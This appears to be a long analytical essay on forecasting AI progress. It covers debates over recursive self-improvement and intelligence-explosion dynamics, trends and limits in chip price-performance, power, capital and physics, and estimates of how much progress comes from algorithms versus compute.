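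Chips could keep improving at the old rate, even with faster researchers, if they also became harder to improve. But if researchers doubled in speed with every doubling in chips, each doubling would have to take twice as much research as the last. Historically, the increase was about 14 per cent. Manufacturing delays could also slow progress, but it would be a coincidence if they slowed it to exactly the old rate.

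Yudkowsky's main argument is that two laws fit the history of computing equally well. Computing power may grow exponentially with calendar time, or with the time that researchers spend thinking and experimenting. The two laws make the same predictions while the researchers are people whose brains run at a constant speed, but different predictions once the researchers speed up. Because the historical data fit both laws, *Sustained Strong Recursion* argues for the second on the grounds that chips improve through researchers' work rather than the passage of time.

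One objection is that engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so the historical curve already includes the feedback. In a thought experiment answering this, Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling might take 19 months instead of 18. With computers from ten years in the future, it might take 17. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, moving them to chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster. One commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought engineers could do it with clusters of old machines, but admitted that he had no inside knowledge of Intel's work.

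His figures are guesses, but the distinction is useful because it depends on how much of the research the computers do. If AI helps only a little, the old curve remains a reasonable guide. The curve becomes less reliable as AI does more of the research, which can happen well before any machine matches people at everything.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron in it led to 1.0006 new ones, and because some of those appeared only after a delay, the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same figure, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who had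 only a graph of past neutron levels could not have predicted this difference.

Yudkowsky argued that people invented farming, science and computers but could not use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, and could also rewrite its own software or buy time on other people's computers "without the need to build new chip factories first". He compared this feedback to a nuclear reactor, but said the comparison was only an illustration, not evidence that AI will behave like uranium. By then he was using the argument to reject the old date without offering another, and he listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people probably can't know.

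### Hanson on the wider economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI could improve itself in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarizes a view that Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, progress comes from an enormous number of contributors across the economy. Each supplies at most a tiny part of the progress in computer science, and human-level AI wouldn't change that. The first AIs would be expensive and do little of the world's mental work. As they became cheaper they would do more of it, and growth would speed up gradually.

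Hanson had already questioned the link between processor speed and progress in a 1998 email discussion with Hal Finney, Vinge and others, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. He argued that economic growth sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, but hardly sped up during the twentieth century, when processors became vastly faster. He added that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, so the rate at which society can absorb changes has long limited progress.

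The twentieth-century evidence is weaker than it looks, because computers helped researchers rather than replacing them, and Yudkowsky's Intel example suggests that such help has only a small effect. Hanson's point about many contributors is stronger, especially for hardware. Making advanced chips takes mines, chemical plants, toolmakers and power stations, and an AI in one laboratory would have to speed up all of them or wait for them to catch up.

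Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought machine intelligence might shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI could get far ahead of everybody else, but on either view, a forecast of steady two-year doublings would be far too slow once machine intelligence arrives.

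### Felten on exponential growth

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten objected in 2018 to the word "explosion". In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post in his series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he explained that a literal singularity needs growth faster than any exponential. He could think of almost nothing in nature or society that grows that way.

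In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten adds that exponential growth needn't be dramatic. A savings account paying 1 per cent interest grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double. Computing power grew roughly ten-billionfold over several decades, and he thought that even this had changed society only gradually.

Felten then suggested that designing machines might be like chess, where exponential growth in computing has brought only steady gains in rating. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time *T* grows roughly as *T* × log *T*, only slightly faster than linear growth. A machine a million times as intelligent as the first would improve only twice as quickly as one a thousand times as intelligent. He found such diminishing returns very plausible but didn't claim to know that they apply to machine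 design.

He is right that an exponential curve doesn't imply an explosion. But the speed explosion relies on doubling times that get shorter, and his claim that such growth almost never happens is doubtful. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out in the comments that the human population once grew by about 0.001 per cent a year, then 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent, though Christiano agreed that growth rates can't keep rising for ever. So growth can accelerate for a long time without becoming infinite, and that would be enough to make a forecast based on a fixed doubling time wrong.

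### Three feedback loops

Much of the disagreement comes from treating self-improvement as one process. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production, which have very different delays.

| What AI improves | New hardware needed? | Main source of delay | Hardware measure that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | No | Training and testing new models | None |
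| Chip designs | Yes | Making the new chips | Transistor density and price-performance |
| Chip production | Yes | Building more factories | The world's stock of computing hardware |

The argument for a speed explosion considers the chip-design loop but leaves out manufacturing time. Hutter makes a related distinction between "inward" and "outward" explosions. An inward explosion turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, until they are as good as physics allows. An outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers of the same quality, until the accessible matter runs out. Both need new machines at every step, so factories would limit their speed.

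Better algorithms can run on existing chips. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI progress from better algorithms accelerates while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. This would be the worst case for forecasts based on hardware, because AI could go from human level to far above it without any growth in hardware.

### The condition for a software-only explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing forces. Better AI does more research, which speeds up progress, but researchers make the easy improvements first, which slows it down. The paper concludes that the first force is probably stronger.

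To compare the two, suppose that AI does all the research on algorithms. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research proceeds twice as fast. The next doubling then comes sooner than the last one did, provided that it takes less than twice as much research. If *E*ₙ is the research effort that doubling number *n* requires, and *T*ₙ is the time it takes, then:

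*T*ₙ₊₁ / *T*ₙ = ½ × *E*ₙ₊₁ / *E*ₙ

Progress accelerates when *E*ₙ₊₁ / *E*ₙ is less than 2, which means that doubling total research effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency. Researchers often use *r* for the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, so progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1. This is the same threshold as *a* = 1 in the earlier model.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

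| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Years that successive doublings take | Years until efficiency has risen about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 … | 2 |
| 1.5 times | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 … | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 10 |
| 4 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | 1,023 |

The top row is Yudkowsky's speed explosion with a one-year start. Felten's logarithmic example is close to the bottom row, because each doubling takes almost twice as long even though the machine doing the work is twice as intelligent. If each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate, and a forecaster who knew that rate could still project it forward.

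Meeting the condition today would not guarantee a thousandfold gain. Any task needs some minimum amount of computation, so algorithms cannot keep improving forever. The effort per doubling could rise above the threshold long before they reach that limit. Hutter wrote that an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources "seems implausible" even with better algorithms, though he gave no detailed argument.

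The condition also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But they may need to train models to test their ideas, and on fixed hardware each would get half as much computing power for experiments. If doubling the researchers produced only 1.5 times as much research, progress would accelerate only when each doubling of efficiency took less than 1.5 times as much research as the last.

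## How fast computing power grows and how long that can last

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years, a fivefold increase would take more than four and a half years. Higher spending accounts for most of the difference, so how long the growth can last depends on budgets as much as on engineering.

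### Growth rates in late 2026

Most of the available data come from the research group Epoch AI. The rates below for training compute, chip sales and recent price-performance are from its *Trends in AI* (2026). The longer price-performance trend is from its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the growth of the world's stock is from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The density figure compares two of Nvidia's leading chips.

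| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 2016–22 | 1.26 times | 3 years | 30 |
| Price-performance of AI chips since the early 2010s | 1.32 times | 2.5 years | 25 |
| Price-performance of AI chips, 2023–25 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 17 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 7.5 |
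| World's stock of AI chips, 2025 | About 3 times | 8 months | 6 |
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months | 4.3 |

Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. Its H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. Density rose 3.9-fold in six years, doubling about every three years instead of every two, as in Moore's law. Progress has since slowed further. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, began producing its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025 and advertised only about 15 per cent more density than the previous generation.

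AI chips have sped up much faster than that. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, is the loose claim that their speed doubles every year or two. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained the sources of a thousandfold gain over ten years. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 2.5, instructions that do more arithmetic at once contributed 12.5, and skipping multiplications by zero contributed 2. The largest factor, 16, came from using shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs roughly a sixteenth of the area of one that multiplies 32-bit numbers, so far more of them fit on a chip.

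Engineers can't reduce the number of bits used to store each number many more times. AI developers already use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

The recent price-performance figure is more encouraging, because Epoch AI adjusted it for the length of the numbers. But it covers only 12 quarters, and its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent growth a year. The gains were also very uneven, with performance per dollar rising about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives a similar rate. A Blackwell chip from 2025 does 37 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years. But this compares only two chips, and Epoch AI's broader long-run trend is slower. A growth factor of around 1.4 a year is a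 reasonable middle figure.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

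### How much of the growth is cheaper hardware

Training compute has grown through faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI fitted trends to the largest models since 2018 and found that chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. (These multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the three.) Grunewald and Phenicie report in *How AI Chips Are Made* that about 27 per cent of the growth came from faster chips, 40 per cent from more chips and 33 per cent from longer runs.

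But faster chips also cost more, so the gain in speed overstates how much cheaper computing became. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in cost corrects for this. Since 2020, training compute has grown fivefold a year and the cost of a training run 3.5-fold, so the compute a dollar buys must have grown by a factor of 5 ÷ 3.5, or 1.43, a year. This is close to the price-performance trend. Runs have also become about 1.4 times as long each year. Using the same chips for longer costs proportionately more, so longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the 3.5-fold growth in cost, and buying or renting more hardware at once accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

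| Source of growth in training compute | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.43 | 22% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More money spent on hardware at any one time | 2.5 | 57% |

If developers stopped lengthening training runs and raising their budgets, training compute would grow only at the rate in the first row, 1.43 times a year. A thousandfold increase would then take about 19 years, compared with 4.3 years at the present rate.

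The world's stock of chips depends less on spending growth. The large technology companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, while the computing power each dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year. Together these match the growth in sales of computing power, which have multiplied by 2.5 each year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 43 per cent of that growth and higher spending for the rest.

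If spending stopped growing, growth in the stock of computing power would slow only gradually to the rate at which price-performance improves, because companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they already have. Suppose the stock is 3 units, of which companies bought 2 in the last year. If they keep spending the same amount and price-performance rises 1.49-fold a year, they buy 2.98 units in the next year, 4.44 in the year after and 6.62 in the third. The stock doubles in the first year, then grows 1.74-fold in the second and 1.64-fold in the third. Its growth continues to slow toward 1.49-fold a year, and does so faster if old chips wear out.

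Training runs can also grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute for a while if the leading developers use a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, a 20 per cent share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so together they are still gaining on the rest of the industry.

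### The length of a training run

Longer training runs are likely to stop contributing to growth in compute first. A developer is committed to the methods and hardware it has when a run starts, so a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, and a developer wants the best model by a fixed deadline. A run of length *L* has to start *L* years before the deadline, when hardware and algorithms together are only e^(−*gL*) times as effective as they will be at the deadline. The run's effective compute is therefore proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*.

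Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35. The combined growth rate *g* is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and the best length for a training run is 1/*g*, or 0.71 years (about 8.6 months). If the present trend continues, the largest runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

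This is a soft limit, because developers can add chips to a run after it has started, and slower progress would make longer runs worthwhile. But doubling the best run length to 17 months would only double the compute. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

### Chips, packaging and memory

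An AI chip needs three things whose supply is hard to expand quickly: the silicon that does the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data, and advanced packaging to join them. According to Venkat Somala of Epoch AI, packaging and memory limited production in 2025, but silicon did not. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the memory. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features on advanced chips.

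These limits already restrict supply. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the company's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity had reached $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier. The latest increase was mostly for memory, according to the article. About $203 billion of the commitments falls due in the financial year ending January 2028.

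Suppliers with orders like that will build more factories, so a shortage of memory or packaging limits how fast the stock grows in a given year, but not how large it can eventually become. Prices are a more immediate problem. Nvidia plans to charge more from next year to cover its rising costs, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026. A shortage can therefore hold back price-performance even while chip design improves.

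Chip supply may limit AI's growth more later. AI has expanded by taking a growing share of the output of factories that also make chips for phones and computers. Once it uses most of their advanced chips, its growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can build new factories.

### Electric power

Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40 per cent a year, so it doubles every two years. When the stock of computing power triples in a year, as it did in 2025, its electricity use grows to about 2.1 times what it was (3 ÷ 1.4).

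AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. If capacity started at 30 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would reach 3,500 gigawatts, the world's average electricity output today, around the end of 2032. Growth has to slow well before then, unless power companies expand at a rate that no country has come near.

Power may limit individual sites sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors supply. The largest systems today are approaching one gigawatt, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Developers can get around this limit by splitting a training run across several sites. Allowing for this, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be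 feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers disclose little, so someone may have run a larger one since. Growing from Grok 4's total to 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a 400-fold increase, would take 3.7 years at the present rate. At that rate, power would begin to limit the largest runs in about 2029.

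Construction plans already suggest that growth in the computing power of the largest data centers will slow somewhat. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the current record, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If the doubling continued at the same pace, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Another company could still build a larger site by that date, but if construction takes two years, it would need to have started already.

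### Capital

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and most of it went on AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less.

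Nvidia reported in November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It expects revenue to grow by a further 75 per cent in its next financial year. So far there is no sign that customers are cutting back.

However, capital spending at these four companies is overtaking the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI found that, with Oracle included, spending had been growing 70 per cent a year and cash 23 per cent, and that the two trends crossed at around the third quarter of 2026. By November, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, Microsoft was the only one of the four largest spenders whose operations still brought in more than it invested.

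Companies can borrow to cover the difference for some time. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they take in. The five have also committed to over $3 trillion of future leases and purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*, although some of Meta's leases run for 30 years and not all of the money is for data centres.

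Some of the financing now comes from the chip supplier. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a site in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. These guarantees keep construction going, but they also make part of the demand for Nvidia's chips depend on Nvidia's credit.

Revenue could justify a lot more investment. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But even very profitable spending can't grow faster than the economy for long. Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If it keeps growing 70 per cent a year while the world economy grows 5 per cent in money terms, it will reach 10 per cent of output in 2031 and 25 per cent in 2033, which is roughly the share the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories.

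Spending growth will therefore probably slow before 2031, and a fall in share prices or a disappointing year for AI revenue could slow it much sooner. The main exception would be if AI made the economy grow far faster.

### Physical limits

Price-performance can keep improving after budgets level off, but not forever, because chips turn electricity into heat and each operation requires a minimum amount of energy.

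The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is the least heat that erasing one bit of information can release. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations on 16-bit numbers per joule, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. How far this is from the limit depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. A multiplication takes roughly a thousand elementary logic steps, and if each step erases one bit, the H100 uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy. If a better circuit could multiply while erasing only 16 bits, the minimum would be lower, and the H100 would use about 16 million times that amount.

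Today's chip technology, CMOS, will hit a limit long before that. Its transistors need far more than the Landauer energy to switch reliably, and moving data along wires takes energy too. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the best possible CMOS processor would be about 200 times as efficient as those of the time.

| Limit | Possible improvement on the H100 | Doublings | Date at one doubling every two years |
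|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible CMOS | About 200 times | 7–8 | Late 2030s |
| Landauer limit, 1,000 bits erased per operation | About 250,000 times | 18 | Late 2050s |
| Landauer limit, 16 bits erased per operation | About 16 million times | 24 | About 2070 |

The H100 came out in 2022, so perhaps two of these doublings are already over. That leaves five or six for CMOS.

A limit on energy efficiency would eventually limit how far the price of computing can fall. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. With cooling and other overheads it draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so at seven cents a kilowatt-hour it uses a little over $4,000 of electricity in five years. If efficiency stopped improving, then even if manufacturers eventually gave the chips away, the total cost of computing would fall only about sevenfold, which is just under three doublings of computing per dollar.

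The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in principle use less energy. Such machines tend to be slow and need extra circuitry, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Cooling the chips also lowers the limit, but running the refrigerator uses up the energy saved.

### Whether new technology can continue the trend

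Kurzweil expected the curve to continue because it had continued through earlier changes of technology. Vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors, each time as the older technology reached its limits. This history is a fair reason not to treat the CMOS limit as the end of progress, but a weaker reason to expect any particular rate. The shortfall in price-performance by 2020 showed that the rate can fall.

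Recent chip design provides better evidence for continued growth. A chip's usefulness depends on more than its arithmetic speed, because the chip often has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. So designers can still get large gains by improving memory and connections, though these gains help more with running models than with training them.

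Prices could also fall without any new technology. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. If competition removed that margin entirely, the same chips would cost a quarter as much, a one-time gain of two doublings in performance per dollar. Google already designs its own chips, and one of them gives it about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip of 2025.

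Those who expect a slowdown around 2030 mostly point to spending. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require them to more than double investment every year. The paper describes this as unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon", but does not predict that progress will stop abruptly, since chips would still improve and even flat spending would increase the total stock of chips for years.

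Much of the argument about whether the trend will continue is therefore about two different trends, price-performance and training compute. Designers could keep price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year well into the 2030s, and the growth of training compute could still fall by more than half around 2030. Keeping price-performance growth from ending would take a new technology, but only much faster economic growth could prevent the slowdown in training compute.

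### Factors of ten in 10 and 30 years

Adding up the same sources of growth gives a rough budget for the largest training run. The table gives each source in factors of ten, so 2 means a hundredfold increase.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.2–1.7 | 1.7–4.5 |
| Higher spending | 0.6–1.1 | 0.9–1.4 |
| Larger share of the world's chips, and longer runs | 0.3–1.3 | 0.3–1.3 |
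| Total | 2.1–4.1 | 2.9–7.2 |

The row for cheaper computing extends the slower and faster price-performance trends for the first ten years. Over 30 years, its low figure assumes that progress ends at the CMOS limit, and its high figure assumes that new technology keeps up a doubling every two years, which is within the Landauer limit. The spending row assumes that AI investment rises from 1 per cent of world output to between 3 and 10 per cent, in an economy that grows 3 per cent a year after inflation. The third row allows for a combined gain of between twofold and twentyfold. It is the least certain because developers rarely disclose how much of their compute goes into one run.

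A reasonable central guess is therefore that computing power will grow by about three factors of ten in the next ten years and five in the next 30. Continued fivefold annual growth would give 7 and 21 factors of ten. At that pace, the next two would arrive by the end of 2029, so a large part of the growth available by 2056 may come in the next few years.

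## How much of AI's progress comes from hardware

If training compute grows more slowly after 2030, AI progress will slow only to the extent that compute was driving it. Progress also comes from better methods, including new network designs, cleaner training data and procedures that waste less computation. Most estimates attribute more of the progress to compute than to methods, at least up to 2025. But some of the most important methods deliver their full benefit only with enormous amounts of compute, so these estimates are less informative than they seem.

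### Measuring better methods

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. One early benchmark was the performance of AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made deep learning famous in 2012. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 developers could match it with 1/44 of the compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

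In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did the same for programs that predict text. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of writing. Few of the models performed equally well, so they fitted an equation relating performance to compute and date, and used it to estimate how the compute needed for a given level of performance had changed. It halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year. The 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or gains of 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year.

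*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total gain from algorithms in a 2024 study at about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew roughly ten-millionfold. That is about 4.3 factors of ten from algorithms and 7 from compute, so algorithms account for 38 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 study gives a range, attributing 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to more compute and data and 5 to 40 per cent to new algorithms.

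Better chips contribute much less to AI's progress than total compute does, because developers have got most of their extra compute by spending more and training longer. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, compute supplies 61 per cent of the growth in effective compute. The amount of computing that a given sum buys grows 1.43-fold a year, which supplies only about 14 per cent of that growth.

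Three newer studies used different measures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tracked the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, and estimated that it had fallen 700-fold by 2026. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models evaluated on different tests on one scale and estimated the gain from two generations of Meta's LLaMA models.

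| Study | Performance held fixed | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–19 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction | 2012–23 | 2.8-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Text prediction at GPT-2's level | 2019–26 | 2.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | Early 2023 to late 2024 | About 3.4-fold |
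| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined scale of many tests | LLaMA generations | 4- to 8-fold |

The estimates agree less closely than they appear to. The interval for one of the LLaMA estimates runs from no gain to a tenfold gain per year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

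### Gains that grow with scale

To find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design, because the improvements overlap. Judging by other studies, the inventions they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. That left a factor of more than 200 to explain.

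Researchers found much of the efficiency gain from better algorithms by comparing model designs at different scales. Before 2017, a typical language model was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Developers then switched to the transformer, which can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The estimated gap was 77-fold for the larger training runs of 2017.

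The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a rule that developers followed until 2022, which put too much of a growing compute budget into bigger models and too little into more training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests the mistake lasted for years partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute levels of 2023, the two changes together account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in factors of ten.

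That estimate relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

A calculation shows why such gains are hard to classify. Suppose the error of an old design falls as compute to the power −0.05, the error of a new design falls as compute to the power −0.06, and the two perform equally well at some small starting amount of compute. To match the old design running on a million times that amount, the new design needs only (10⁶)^(5/6), or 10⁵, times the starting amount, so it is ten times as efficient. At 10¹² times the starting amount, it is a hundred times as efficient. If compute budgets grow fivefold a year, measured efficiency improves by about 31 per cent a year without any new inventions.

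Some efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, so they cannot be credited to design or hardware alone. More important for a forecast, they stop when compute stops growing. Effective compute hides this dependence by using one efficiency figure for every scale. A forecast that holds hardware fixed but lets efficiency rise at its historical rate may therefore include gains that would have required larger training runs.

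The GPT-2 comparison is good evidence that not all progress is like this. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of the 700-fold reduction, and the comparison holds performance at GPT-2's level even though the industry's budgets have grown. Better data may explain much of the reduction. Epoch AI thinks improvements in data quality could account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their totals because the existing estimates were too uncertain.

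Better methods also matter more for small models than for the best ones. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effect of training compute from improvements shared across the industry, each developer's own techniques, and peculiarities of individual models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent, a low passing mark, fell 50-fold. Among the top-ranked models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

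That last figure is probably too high. Their comparison of leading models starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B and leaves out GPT-4, a much better model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. It ends with GPT-4.5, which they estimate used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train by their formula, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times the estimate for the later Grok 4.

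If compute actually grew 500-fold, it supplied about 76 per cent of the combined growth from compute and shared methods, instead of 81 per cent. Measuring from GPT-4 would lower that share further, though compute would probably still supply more than half.

### The falling cost of a test score

Cheaper chips and better models together lower the price customers pay for AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It includes all the text a model generates while working out its answer, so a model with a low price per word doesn't count as cheaper if it needs far more words.

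In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could correctly answer about 81 per cent of the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond (a score of 75 per cent after adjusting for random guessing) for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Chips account for little of the 13-fold annual fall in cost. The computing a dollar buys has grown 1.32- to 1.49-fold a year, which accounts for 11 to 16 per cent of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Other causes must have cut the cost about nine- or tenfold a year. In early 2026, when the rental price of chips rose, hardware may even have raised the cost.

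Better models are only one of those causes. The first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until its rivals catch up, and Roodman and Bye suggest this may be why costs fall fastest at the beginning. The cost of a newly reached score falls 66 per cent a quarter, but two years later it falls 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Without the effect of cheaper chips, the slower rate is a little over threefold a year, close to several of the estimates for training efficiency. AI companies may also be selling at a loss, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the article.

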